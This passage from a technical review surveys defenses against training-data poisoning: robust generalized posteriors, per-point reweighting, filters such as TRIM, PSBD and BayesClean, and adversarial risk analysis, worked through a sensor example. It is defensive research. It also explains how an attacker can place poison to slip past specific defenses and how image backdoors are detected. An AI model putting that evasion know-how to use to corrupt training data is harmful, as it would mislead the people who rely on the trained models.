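To remove the bias, the analyst has to treat readings differently according to how well they fit. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, showed that she can do so without writing down a new probability model. They update the prior with a loss, a number that measures how badly a parameter value θ accounts for the data. The generalized posterior is proportional to

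prior(θ) × exp(−β n Lₙ(θ))

Here Lₙ(θ) is the average loss over the n points, and β, often called the temperature, sets how much the data count relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1, the result is the ordinary posterior. Bissiri and colleagues regard their procedure as a coherent way to update beliefs when the true likelihood is unknown, a description that fits poisoned data well.

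A robust choice of loss comes from the density-power divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Apart from a term that does not involve θ, it is

Lₙ(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx − (1 + 1/γ) × average of p_θ(yᵢ)^γ

where p_θ is the model's density and γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. As γ approaches 0, the loss approaches the ordinary one. The logarithm of a density can fall without limit, but a density raised to a positive power cannot fall below 0, so no reading can add more than a fixed amount to the loss.

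For the sensor, the integral is the same for every center, so only the average matters. The posterior peaks at a weighted mean of the readings, where a reading at distance y from the center has relative weight exp(−γy²/2). With γ = 0.5, the weight is about 0.37 at a distance of 2 and 0.0000001 at a distance of 8. The five readings at 8 therefore shift the center by less than one ten-millionth, and the analyst gets almost exactly the center she would get from the 95 clean readings alone.

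A flat prior no longer works with these likelihoods, because the loss levels off far from the data and the posterior would integrate to infinity. The analyst needs a proper prior, though it can be very wide.

The closely related gamma divergence uses ratios of the same integrals. When the spread is known, it gives the same estimate of the center. In Fujisawa and colleagues' regression experiment, a posterior based on the gamma divergence kept the error near the noise level of 1 even with 40% of the responses shifted, a fraction at which the Student-t model failed. Their own method, Hölder–Bayes, performed similarly and also estimates the contamination fraction.

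The analyst has to choose γ. A larger value gives more protection but makes the estimate less precise on clean data. With clean normal data, matching the average's precision takes about 1% more readings at γ = 0.1, 19% more at γ = 0.5, and 54% more at γ = 1, which is nearly as many as the median needs. At γ = 0.1, a reading at 8 still has 4% of a central reading's weight. Fujisawa and colleagues list a data-driven way to choose γ as an open question.

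She must also set β, which matters if she wants to treat the result as a probability. In *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) hold that someone who updates this way must, like any other Bayesian, be prepared to offer odds according to her posterior, which requires calibrating the loss against the prior. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the sensor posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14, but the estimated center varies between clean samples by only about 0.11, so odds based on this posterior would be too cautious.

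An attacker can also exploit the calibration. Fujisawa and colleagues' default sets β from the sample variance, which has the same effect as rescaling the data to unit spread. The sample variance is not robust. Five readings at 8 raise it from 1 to about 4, which makes the posterior 16% narrower, and five readings at 8,000 would make the posterior more than six times narrower. Its center would stay in the right place, but the analyst would be far too confident in it. Fujisawa and colleagues mention that she could use a more robust measure of spread instead, which she would need to do against an attacker.

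The next table compares the posterior centers when the attacker plants five readings at 8 or five readings at 2. The true center is 0 in both cases.

| Method | Center, five at 8 | Center, five at 2 | Extra readings needed on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood | 0.40 | 0.10 | none |
| Normal likelihood, power 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | none |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8% |
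| Density-power loss, γ = 0.5 | below 0.000001 | 0.07 | 19% |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 | 57% |

The robust posteriors perform much better than the median when the poison is far away and about as well when it is close.

### A weight for every point

The weights so far follow from a formula, but Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016) infer each point's weight in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*. They raise the likelihood of point i to its own power wᵢ, put a prior on the weights that favors values near 1, and compute a joint posterior over the weights and the parameters. Tempering uses one power for every point, while this method can reduce the weight of the five bad readings and leave the others alone.

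The prior keeps the method from discarding data freely. Lowering a weight reduces the penalty for a badly fitting point but incurs a cost under the prior, and the exchange is worthwhile only when the point's log-likelihood is very low. With a Gamma(a, b) prior, the best weight for a given parameter value is

wᵢ = (a − 1) / (b − log-likelihood of point i)

For the normal sensor model, this formula gives weights proportional to 1/(ν + r²), with ν = 2b + 1.84. Setting b to 1.08 therefore reproduces the relative weights of the Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and a reading at 8 again gets 6% of a central reading's weight. Reweighting has the advantage of working for any model whose likelihood is a product over data points, provided that the reweighted density has a finite total. The analyst does not need to invent a heavy-tailed version of the model.

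Wang and colleagues use the Gamma prior only for theory, because it can also raise weights without limit. In practice they prefer a Beta prior, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1, or a Dirichlet prior, which fixes the sum of the weights at n. They prove that under all three priors, a point's influence on the posterior mean goes to zero as its likelihood goes to zero.

In one simulation, a router's waiting times averaged 5, but during network failures, which produced 25% of the data, they averaged 50. The ordinary posterior was centered at 18 with little uncertainty. The reweighted posterior was centered at 5, and it remained accurate with failure rates up to 45%. With no failures, it did as well as the ordinary model. In another test, on a million movie ratings, some or all of the films watched by 1% or 2% of users were replaced with random ones. The reweighted model predicted held-out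 data equally well with or without the corruption, and better than the original model in every case.

The model also gave low weights to some legitimate data. In the clean movie data, it discounted enthusiasts who watched many films from many genres. In a simulation of color blindness, where family history predicts the condition strongly for men and weakly for women, the method concentrated on the men and treated the women's data as a poor fit. Wang and colleagues present this as a success, since the analyst recovers the dominant pattern. A defender who takes low weights as evidence of tampering would wrongly accuse the minority group.

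Bhatia, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Robustness*, object that such methods depend on the choice of prior for the weights. Related methods give each data point its own copy of the parameters, and Bhatia, Ma and colleagues find little theory about which kinds of outliers these methods can tolerate.

### The posterior influence function

Statisticians need a way to check that a posterior resists outliers without testing every possible outlier. The usual tool is the posterior influence function. Take the distribution Pₙ that gives each of the n readings equal weight, move a tiny share ε of the total weight to a single point z, and recompute the posterior. The influence function is the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes:

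PIF(z, θ) = limit, as ε → 0, of [π(θ | (1 − ε)Pₙ + εδ_z) − π(θ | Pₙ)] / ε

where δ_z puts all its weight on z. For the ordinary sensor posterior with a flat prior, this works out to n(θ − ȳ)(z − ȳ)π(θ), which grows in proportion to z. An attacker can make the effect as large as he likes by choosing a larger reading.

The influence function of a generalized posterior depends on how z changes the loss at θ, compared with how it changes the loss on average over the posterior. Under the density-power loss, z enters only through p_θ(z)^γ, which lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, so the influence function is bounded over every z and θ. Fujisawa and colleagues prove this for their own posterior and call a posterior with this property globally bias-robust. As z moves far away, p_θ(z)^γ goes to zero and the effect stops depending on z, so a reading at 8,000 has no more effect than one at 80.

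A bounded influence function prevents a single extreme value from dominating the analysis. It can't be used to predict what happens when 5% or 40% of the data is bad, because it is a derivative at zero contamination. Multiplying it by the contaminated fraction ε approximates the effect when ε is small, but a large group of planted points also changes which points look central, and the derivative does not account for that.

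In the sensor example, the derivative greatly underestimates the shift when many readings are planted. Suppose the attacker plants readings at 3 and the analyst uses the density-power loss with γ = 0.5. The derivative predicts that the center will shift by about 0.58ε. With 5 planted readings out of 100, the predicted shift is 0.029 and the actual shift is 0.032. With 40, the predicted shift is 0.23, but the center actually moves to about 1.65. As the center moves towards the planted readings, their weights rise and those of the clean readings fall, which moves the center further. The plain average would have been 1.2 and the median 0.97, so the robust posterior does worst here.

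The Student-t posterior for the sensor also limits the influence of any single point, so a defender could not use that property to predict which of the two models would withstand 40% contamination in Fujisawa and colleagues' regression. Fujisawa and colleagues do bound the bias at a fixed contamination fraction, but their bound is small only if the tail overlap between the outliers and the clean model is small, and an attacker can choose the amount of overlap.

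### Sampling from the clean posterior

In 2019, Bhatia and colleagues sought a guarantee for Bayesian inference like those in robust statistics, which hold for a finite sample and a fixed ε. Their target is the clean posterior, the one an analyst would compute if she could delete the poisoned points.

Rob-ULA is a robust version of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a posterior. The ordinary algorithm starts at some parameter value and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the posterior density, plus a random disturbance. After many steps, the values it visits are distributed approximately like the posterior. The direction of each step depends on the sum of one gradient per data point, and one extreme point can dominate that sum. Rob-ULA replaces the sum with n times a robust estimate of the average gradient, computed with one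 of the two 2016 methods for robust estimation in high dimensions.

In one dimension, the robust estimate is the average of the gradients in the shortest interval that contains a share (1 − ε)² of them. For the sensor with ε = 0.05, that interval holds about 90 of the 100 gradients. It leaves out all five readings at 8 and about five clean ones, so the samples gather around a value close to 0.

The guarantee limits the squared Wasserstein distance between the samples and the clean posterior, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After enough steps, the squared distance is at most an error that the analyst can make arbitrarily small plus a term of order ε times the logarithm of the dimension, so the distance itself is at most of order √ε, up to the logarithm. More data or more steps do not reduce the second term. The analyst has to supply ε,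 which must be small enough, and the log posterior has to be smooth and curved like an upside-down bowl. Neural networks do not meet that condition, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover their own tests on logistic regression.

The mild dependence on dimension is the method's main advantage over likelihoods that weight each point by its fit. In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements per reading, the planted points lie as far from the true center as the clean ones, so a multivariate Student-t likelihood with 4 degrees of freedom does not discount them. Its estimate of the center is off by about 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the plain average.

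A robust posterior close to the clean one can still mislead an analyst who has a lot of data. With 10,000 readings of the original sensor, the clean posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01, but an attacker with 5% of the data can move any method's center 0.066 from the truth. A robust posterior with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.014 would then give almost no probability to values near the truth. Its width reflects the chance error in the readings but not the uncertainty about which of them are clean.

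Coarsening is the only method here whose posterior stops narrowing as data accumulates. With α = 230, its standard deviation would level off at 0.066. Miller and Dunson's theory also permits measures of distance other than relative entropy, and for large samples the coarsened posterior is then proportional to the prior times exp(−α × distance). Using the density-power divergence as the distance would give a generalized posterior in which α replaces βn. This posterior would resist distant outliers without becoming too narrow. However, Miller and Dunson's applications use only relative entropy and variations on it, and the analyst would still need some idea of ε to choose α.

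### Accidents and attackers

None of the papers that introduced these methods tested them against an attacker who knew the defender's likelihood and chose his points to exploit it. Wang and colleagues used network failures, missing groups and randomly replaced movies. Miller and Dunson used models that were slightly wrong, such as mixtures whose components were not quite normal. Fujisawa and colleagues added random errors with a large mean to randomly chosen points. Bhatia and colleagues come closest, with a theorem that covers an outlier distribution chosen by an adversary, but their experiments used a shifted normal distribution and labels flipped at random on medical and credit data.

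In the sensor example, an attacker who knows the method can work out where to place poisoned readings. A reading shifts the posterior most when it is 2 from the center under the Student-t likelihood with 4 degrees of freedom, and 1.4 from the center under the density-power loss with γ = 0.5. Five readings placed at those distances shift either posterior by about 0.083, not far above the error floor of 0.066. So with one measured quantity, a known spread and little poison, both methods give nearly the best possible protection against such an attacker. They also give a full posterior and don't require knowing ε.

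With many measurements or more poison, this protection can fail, as the 1,000-measurement example and the 40 readings at 3 showed.

An attacker might also delete or duplicate genuine records, as in Naveiro and colleagues' work, so that every value in the dataset still comes from the clean distribution. A likelihood that discounts poorly fitting readings cannot restore deleted ones. If the attacker deletes the five lowest of 100 clean readings, the ordinary posterior center moves by about 0.105 and the Student-t center by about 0.08.

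## Bayesian filtering of suspect training points

A robust likelihood limits a bad point's effect on one analysis but leaves the point in the dataset, so anyone who later trains on that data needs the same protection. Filtering tries to find and remove the poisoned points. It works with any training method, including those without a likelihood to adjust, and produces a list of suspect points for people to check. Detection can also defeat the whole attack, because a defender who notices poisoning may discard the entire training set (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*).

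A Bayesian filter calculates the probability that each training point is poisoned and drops the point if that probability is high enough to justify the risk of losing good data.

### The probability that a point is poison

The defender starts from Huber's mixture, but she now needs a density for the poison, q, as well as one for the clean data, p. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(poison | x) = εq(x) / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)]

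Suppose the sensor's operator expects 5% of the readings to be poisoned. Clean readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. She doesn't know what the attacker wants, so she models his readings with a much wider normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 100.

For a reading at 8, the clean density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the poison density is 0.029. Even though she expects 19 clean readings for every planted one, this reading is about 300 billion times more likely to be poison than clean. For a reading at 2, the densities are 0.054 and 0.039, and the formula gives

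(0.05 × 0.039) / (0.95 × 0.054 + 0.05 × 0.039) ≈ 0.04

The result at 8 hardly depends on q, because any spread-out distribution gives a reading there far more probability than the clean model does. The result at 2 is much more sensitive. If she suspected that the attacker was planting values very close to 2 to escape notice, and used a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 for q, the probability would be 0.80 instead of 0.04. The filter's accuracy for points near the clean data therefore depends on her guess about the attacker. Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder–Bayes avoids that guess by scoring points with a model of the clean data alone.

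In practice she also has to estimate the center from data that includes the poison. She can start with the plain average, calculate each reading's probability of being clean, recompute the average using those probabilities as weights, and repeat. In the example with five readings at 8, the starting average is 0.4. The planted readings are 7.6 away from it, so they lose almost all their weight in the first round, and the center settles near 0.

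To keep every reading, the defender can use the mixture as the likelihood. A reading with probability P of being poison then has a relative weight of 1 − 0.99P, so the mixture is another heavy-tailed likelihood.

### When to drop a point

Whether to drop a suspect reading depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that keeping a poisoned reading causes a loss of 10 and dropping a clean one causes a loss of 1. If the probability of poison is P, the expected loss is 10P for keeping the reading and 1 − P for dropping it. Dropping it is better when 10P > 1 − P, which means P > 1/11, or about 0.09.

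For the sensor, that rule drops every reading more than 2.44 from the center, including about 1.5% of the clean ones. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 1/2 and the cutoff would rise to 3.26. If she kept the ten-to-one weighting but expected 20% poison instead of 5%, the cutoff would be 1.67 and she would lose 9% of her clean readings.

An attacker who knows the cutoff can plant five readings just inside it, at 2.4, and shift the average by 0.12, almost twice the error floor. Judged alone, each reading is probably clean, and the rule does not check whether several such readings fall on the same side.

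Using a fixed ratio between the harm of keeping a poisoned point and the harm of removing a clean one is also a simplification, because both harms vary. A planted reading at 8 shifts the average of 100 readings by 0.08, while one at 1 shifts it by 0.01. Removing one clean sensor reading hardly matters, but in a medical dataset the points that fit worst may be the only records of patients with a rare condition.

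### Filtering by impact, error and trusted labels

The first defenses that filtered out poisoned training data did not calculate probabilities. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could ruin SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter, by sending mail full of ordinary words. The filter learned these messages as spam and began to treat legitimate mail as spam too. When the attacker controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

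Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains a filter with and without each new message and excludes the message if it makes the filter much worse on a set of test messages. The experiments used 20 training messages and 50 test messages. RONI significantly reduced the damage, because a single message containing much of the English dictionary has a large effect on a filter trained on so few messages.

Most poison has a much smaller effect per point. In the sensor example, removing one of five readings planted at 2.4 changes the average by only 0.02, which is easy to miss. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested RONI on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. On one dataset, RONI increased the error of a poisoned model by 18%. RONI's test set may also contain poison.

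Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which filters out training points that fit the model badly. The defender first estimates how many points are poisoned. TRIM fits the model to a random subset the size of the presumed clean data, then selects the same number of points with the smallest errors from the full training set. It refits the model to those points and repeats the selection until the loss stops changing.

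If TRIM finds the subset with the lowest loss, the model's error on the clean points in that subset is bounded, whatever method the attacker uses. Suppose there are n clean points and the attacker adds sn more. TRIM keeps n points and could keep exactly the clean ones, so the best subset has a total loss no greater than theirs. At least (1 − s)n of the points in that subset are clean, so their average squared error is at most 1/(1 − s) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. When the poison amounts to 20% of the clean data, the factor is 1.25. However, TRIM may stop at a subset that is not the best one, and the bound does not cover clean points that TRIM discards.

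In tests on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the error without poison. One attack on the warfarin data, at 20% poison, had changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139%. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large errors without removing any points, more than tripled one poisoned model's error. Jagielski and colleagues explain that their attacks plant points that resemble the training data, while classical robust methods target outliers.

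TRIM and the probability rule rank the sensor readings in the same order, because under the wide poison distribution a reading's probability of being poison rises with its distance from the center. But the probability rule removes every reading whose probability exceeds the threshold, while TRIM removes a number fixed in advance. If the defender set TRIM to remove two readings when there were five bad ones at 8, the remaining three would shift the average by 0.24. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports an experiment in which TRIM was given estimates of the poisoned fraction from 0% to 10%. Test error increased both when the estimate was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean points.

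Proda, a later defense for regression, draws many small random groups of training points so that at least one is likely to contain no poison. It fits a model to each group, finds the training points that fit that model best, refits on those points, and picks the refitted model with the lowest error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran it with groups of five and allowed a 1-in-100,000 chance that every group contained poison. With 20% poison, about a third of the groups are clean, so 29 groups are enough. With 40% poison, Proda needs 143 groups.

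Proda still assumes that the clean points fit together better than the poisoned ones, which can be false when the poison is consistent. For example, if a company's past hiring decisions were biased, the records may still agree with each other. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, deal with such cases by adding a few trusted items from outside the dataset, whose labels experts have verified. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a model trained on the corrected data agree with the trusted items.

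DUTI starts with a heavy penalty on label changes, so it changes few labels, and then halves the penalty repeatedly until it has flagged more items than the experts are willing to check. Items flagged earlier rank as more suspicious, and DUTI also suggests a corrected label for each. The trusted items can be far too few to train a model on, and they don't have to be a random sample. Zhang and colleagues developed DUTI for mislabeled data in general and tested it on simulated errors. They used models whose training has a single best solution, which excludes neural networks.

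Only a filter with a trusted set can expose poison that looks exactly like clean data, and detecting smaller shifts takes a larger set. If the sensor's operator verified 25 readings with a reliable instrument, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.2. That would give her reasonable evidence against a center of 0.4, but she would need about 900 readings to detect a shift of 0.066 with the same confidence. The trusted items also give DUTI no basis for changing labels if the attack has not affected any of them.

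### Backdoors and predictions that are too stable

A filter that looks for large errors can miss backdoored images, because a network learns a backdoor's trigger very easily and may fit those images better than clean ones. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for images on which the network's predictions are unusually stable.

Li and colleagues use dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. If dropout stays on when the network makes predictions, its answers for the same image vary slightly, and many researchers treat this variation as a rough measure of the network's uncertainty. Li and colleagues first expected backdoored images to show less variation than clean ones. This was true of simple attacks, but two subtler attacks produced at least as much variation on backdoored images as on clean ones.

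They then noticed that, at certain dropout rates, a poisoned network changes its predicted class for most clean images, often to the attacker's target class, but keeps its prediction for backdoored ones. Their explanation is that dropout removes the features that identify a clean image, while the strongly learned link to the trigger survives. Their filter, PSBD, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
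2. Using a small set of clean images, which need no labels, find a dropout rate at which about 80% of the clean predictions change while predictions on the training data change much less often.
3. For each training image, measure how far the network's confidence in its original answer falls when dropout is on, averaged over three runs.
4. Flag the image if its confidence falls by less than it does for three-quarters of the clean images.

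Li and colleagues tested PSBD against seven attacks on three image datasets, mostly with 10% of the training data poisoned. On average, it found 99% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 96% in a German traffic sign dataset and 93% in Tiny ImageNet, and it wrongly flagged 12% to 19% of the clean images. Results were similar with 5% of the data poisoned. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual directions in a network's internal features much as the spectral filter does in raw data, found only 44% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and flagged 46% of the clean ones.

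In one CIFAR-10 test with 1% of the images poisoned, PSBD flagged 98% of the poisoned images and 18% of the clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 20 was poisoned. That is below 1/11, the threshold under the ten-to-one rule, so a defender following the rule would keep them all. The defender should drop them only if keeping a poisoned image does at least 19 times as much harm as losing a clean one. Keeping a backdoored image may well be that harmful, since the 500 or so poisoned images in this test were enough for the trigger to work 87% of the time.

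Li and colleagues also tested PSBD against an attacker who knew about it, and it still found at least 97% of the poison. That attacker changed the training objective so that clean images would look as stable as backdoored ones. A poisoner can usually change only the data, not the training process, so the test does not show how well PSBD would detect poisoned data designed to evade it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little theoretical support and that they have not tried it on larger datasets or more complex networks.

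### Trading damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study an attacker who plants many slightly wrong points instead of a few very wrong ones. They argue that this is realistic in industry, where regression models often learn from data from sensors and other connected devices. Because a few suppliers make most of this equipment, one security flaw may give the attacker control of many devices with little extra effort.

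In their attacks, the attacker chooses the planted points to maximize a weighted combination of damage, measured by the model's error on clean data, and stealth, measured by how close the planted points are to where clean points usually lie. He ignores the risk of detection when the weight on damage is 1 and mostly tries to avoid detection when it is 0.1. He knows the training data and the model but not the defense, so he optimizes his attack against an unprotected model.

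The experiments used four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, with between 253 and 9,868 training examples and up to 45% of the data poisoned. They measured how much each defense reduced test error compared with no defense, so a negative result means the defense increased the error.

Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except energy use. Even against attackers who ignored stealth, some defenses helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned and did harm above that. When attackers prioritized stealth, most defenses increased the error. The defenses generally did even worse on small neural networks, which the team tested on the loan and heart disease data.

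A variation on the sensor example shows how a filter can make an estimate worse. Suppose that 30 of the 100 readings are planted at 2 and the 70 clean ones average 0. The plain average is 0.6. TRIM, given the correct number of bad readings, searches for the 70 readings that are closest to each other. Because the 30 planted readings are identical, it keeps all of them, along with the 40 clean readings closest to them. Its estimate is about 1.24, roughly twice as far from the truth as the plain average.

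Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think a similar effect explains their results. As the share of poison grows, it pulls the fitted model so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones, so filters that remove points with large errors remove clean data. In a synthetic example with one input, TRIM began to miss poison at about 24% contamination, although it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

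The comparison on real data was less fair to the older methods. TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI need the number of points to reject set in advance, and the team set them to reject 40% at every level of poisoning. With 5% poison, such a filter discards at least 35 of every 95 clean points. Some of the harm at low poisoning levels may therefore come from this setting rather than the methods, although a real defender who doesn't know ε could easily make the same mistake.

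### BayesClean

To avoid having to choose a number, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the uncertainty of a Bayesian regression model. Their filter, BayesClean, puts a prior on the model's weights, estimates the amount of noise from the data, and calculates a predictive distribution for every training point. This is a normal distribution centered on the model's prediction, with variance

v + xᵀΣx

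where v is the estimated noise variance, x is the point's inputs and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. The second term is the model's uncertainty about its own weights, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Poison that doesn't follow the clean pattern increases v, so the predictive distribution widens as the attack grows.

BayesClean accepts points within half a predictive standard deviation of the prediction, flags points between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations away for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged points too. It does not need ε or a trusted set, and its two cutoffs were the same for every dataset and poisoning level.

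BayesClean did about as well as the other defenses when there was little poison and the attacker ignored stealth. Above roughly 20% to 30% poison, it did better than most of them, including against stealthy attacks. In the synthetic example, it still removed the poison at 30%, well past the point where TRIM failed. DUTI also did well, helped by its trusted set, except on the Boston data, possibly because it had only eight trusted items there for a model with 13 inputs.

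The cutoffs do part of what ε does in other methods. Half a standard deviation on either side of the prediction covers only 38% of normally distributed data, so on a clean dataset BayesClean would discard about 62% of the points, more than the 40% that competing methods were set to reject. This estimate assumes the cutoffs form a band around the prediction, as the paper's text describes. The printed inequalities compare absolute values and would give a somewhat different region.

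The table shows how such a narrow band affects the estimated center after filtering in the sensor example, where the true center is 0. The probability rule uses ε = 0.05, the wide poison distribution and the 1/11 threshold, and TRIM is given the true number of planted readings.

| Method | 5 of 100 readings at 8 | 30 of 100 readings at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability rule | 0.00 | 0.68 |
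| TRIM | 0.00 | 1.24 |
| BayesClean, cutoff 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| BayesClean, cutoff 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.57 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, BayesClean removes every planted reading in both cases, but the center is still wrong. The band is centered on a prediction that the poison has already shifted, so it cuts off more clean readings below the true center than above it. A cutoff of 1.5 nearly eliminates the error from the five distant readings, but it keeps the 30 close ones and does worse than no defense. Repeating the procedure from the new center would help in the first case. In the second, any method would struggle to do much better than the median, whose error is already at the floor for 30% contamination.

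The attacks in the study were not designed to beat BayesClean or any other particular defense. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose a general attack because defenses differ so much in their assumptions. This choice is sound for showing that existing defenses fail. An attack that beats TRIM without being designed to is strong evidence against TRIM, since a better-informed attacker could only do more damage. The results are weaker evidence in favor of BayesClean, because an attacker who knew its rule could plan around it, and the attacker's own points widen the band that determines which points stay.

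## Modeling the poisoner's decision: adversarial risk analysis

The defenses described so far limit, discount or remove the poison without modeling why anyone planted it. Rios Insua and colleagues think the defender should consider the attacker's motives. The attacker chose the poison expecting to gain from it. Planting it took money or effort and may have risked getting him caught, so he is unlikely to bother with an attack unless the gain outweighs these drawbacks. His aims also suggest where the poison lies, as in the sensor example.

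A defender cannot rely on past attacks alone, because a new defense changes which attacks are worth making. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention and switch to several smaller ones. A bank that relied only on the history of fraud would keep looking for huge transactions, though it could have expected the switch by considering the fraudsters' incentives.

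Rios Insua and colleagues also suggest that robust likelihoods, such as Miller and Dunson's coarsening, could help protect models from attackers. Their own method, adversarial risk analysis (ARA), dates from 2009. It puts into practice an idea published in 1982 by Kadane and Larkey, and also by Raiffa, that a player in a game can treat the opponent's move as an uncertain event and assign probabilities to it. Analysts had used ARA on problems such as piracy and counterterrorism before anyone applied it to machine learning.

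### Games that assume common knowledge

Most researchers who model the attacker's choice use game theory. Dalvi and colleagues started this line of work in 2004 with a model in which a classifier and an adversary take turns. The classifier is trained on data presumed clean, the adversary finds the best attack on that classifier, the classifier is retrained to resist the attack, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues chose this simplified version because computing a full equilibrium quickly becomes too complex.

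Brückner and Scheffer (2011) proposed Stackelberg prediction games, in which one side moves first. The defender chooses the parameters d of a predictive model. The attacker sees them and picks the transformation a of the data that minimizes his own cost. She can work out his reply in advance, so she solves

minimize c_D(d, a*(d)) over d, where a*(d) minimizes c_A(d, a) over a

Here c_D and c_A are the defender's and the attacker's costs. The attacker sees what the defender did, so he does not need to know her costs, but she needs to know his costs exactly, along with every transformation open to him. The calculation also puts one optimization inside another, which is so hard that Brückner and Scheffer kept to simple cases with exact solutions.

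In the Nash prediction games that Brückner and colleagues published in 2012, both sides move at once. A solution is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. To find it, each side needs to know the other's cost function.

The order of moves in the Stackelberg game fits evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoner acts before the model has any parameters to observe. For the game to describe poisoning, the defender's first move has to be something she chooses before the attack, such as a filter or a training method.

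The main objection to these games is that they assume common knowledge. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, a review that favors ARA, calls this assumption untenable in security, and Dalvi and colleagues themselves admitted that it was strong.

Bayesian games, which Harsanyi introduced in 1967, relax the common-knowledge assumption. Each player has a private type that determines their payoffs and beliefs, and the other players have only a probability distribution over that type. Großhans and colleagues applied this idea to regression against an adversary in 2013. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, described the 2013 paper as the only attempt to relax common knowledge in this field.

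A Bayesian game lets the defender be unsure what the attacker wants, but it requires a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same distribution over types and each knows that the other does. If the defender thinks there is a 30% chance that her attacker is a business rival, the attacker has to know that her figure is 30%. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) mentions methods that drop the common prior and says that they have not been widely adopted.

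### From aims to a probability of attack

ARA advises only one side. The defender never has to find a solution that suits both players, so she can use whatever she believes about the attacker without supposing that he knows it. Joshi and colleagues set out the calculation as a simulation, which in outline runs as follows:

1. List the possible defenses d and attacks a. For each pair, estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be for the defender.
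2. Put probability distributions on what the attacker would gain or lose from each outcome, and on how likely he thinks each outcome is.
3. Draw one set of gains and one set of beliefs from these distributions. Together they make one imaginary attacker. Calculate his expected utility from every attack and record the attack he would choose.
4. Repeat step 3 many times for each defense. The share of imaginary attackers who choose a is the estimate of p(a | d), the probability of that attack given that defense.
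5. For each defense, average the defender's own utility over the attacks, using these probabilities, and pick the defense with the highest average.

If the defender knew the attacker's payoffs and beliefs exactly, all the imaginary attackers would be identical. Each p(a | d) would then be 0 or 1, and the defender would make the same choice as in the Stackelberg game.

Step 3 assumes that the attacker maximizes his expected utility. Joshi and colleagues point out that the defender can replace this assumption with another, such as that the attacker does not think strategically at all. If she has relevant experience, she can also skip the simulation and estimate p(a | d) from that experience.

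Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues give example distributions for step 2, with a spammer as the attacker. They use gamma distributions for his gain when a message gets through and his loss when the filter catches it, because guesses at the average and spread are enough to specify one. They also treat the cost of altering the message and his appetite for risk as random.

### A simulated poisoner

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model on data that outsiders can contribute to. An attacker gains V if he poisons the model successfully. The defender knows only that V is between 0 and 10, so she gives it a uniform distribution over that range. The attacker can make a crude attack at a cost of 1 or a stealthy one at a cost of 3. Without a filter, either attack succeeds with probability 0.9. With a filter, the crude attack succeeds with probability 0.1 and the stealthy one with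 probability 0.6. The attacker can see whether there is a filter.

His expected net gain is the probability of success times V, minus the cost:

| Attack | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.9V − 1 | 0.1V − 1 |
| Stealthy | 0.9V − 3 | 0.6V − 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A hypothetical attacker with V = 3 makes the crude attack if there is no filter, for a net gain of 1.7. If there is a filter, either attack would give him a net loss, so he does not attack. An attacker with V = 8 also makes the crude attack if there is no filter, for a net gain of 6.2, but a filter makes him switch to the stealthy attack, for a net gain of 1.8.

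This example is simple enough to solve without simulation. With no filter, the crude attack is always better than the stealthy one, and it is worthwhile whenever V exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. So p(crude | no filter) is about 0.89. With a filter, the crude attack is never worthwhile, because V cannot exceed 10, and the stealthy attack is worthwhile whenever V exceeds 5. So p(stealthy | filter) is 0.5. In both cases, the attacker otherwise does nothing. A simulation with 10,000 draws would estimate these probabilities to within about 0.01.

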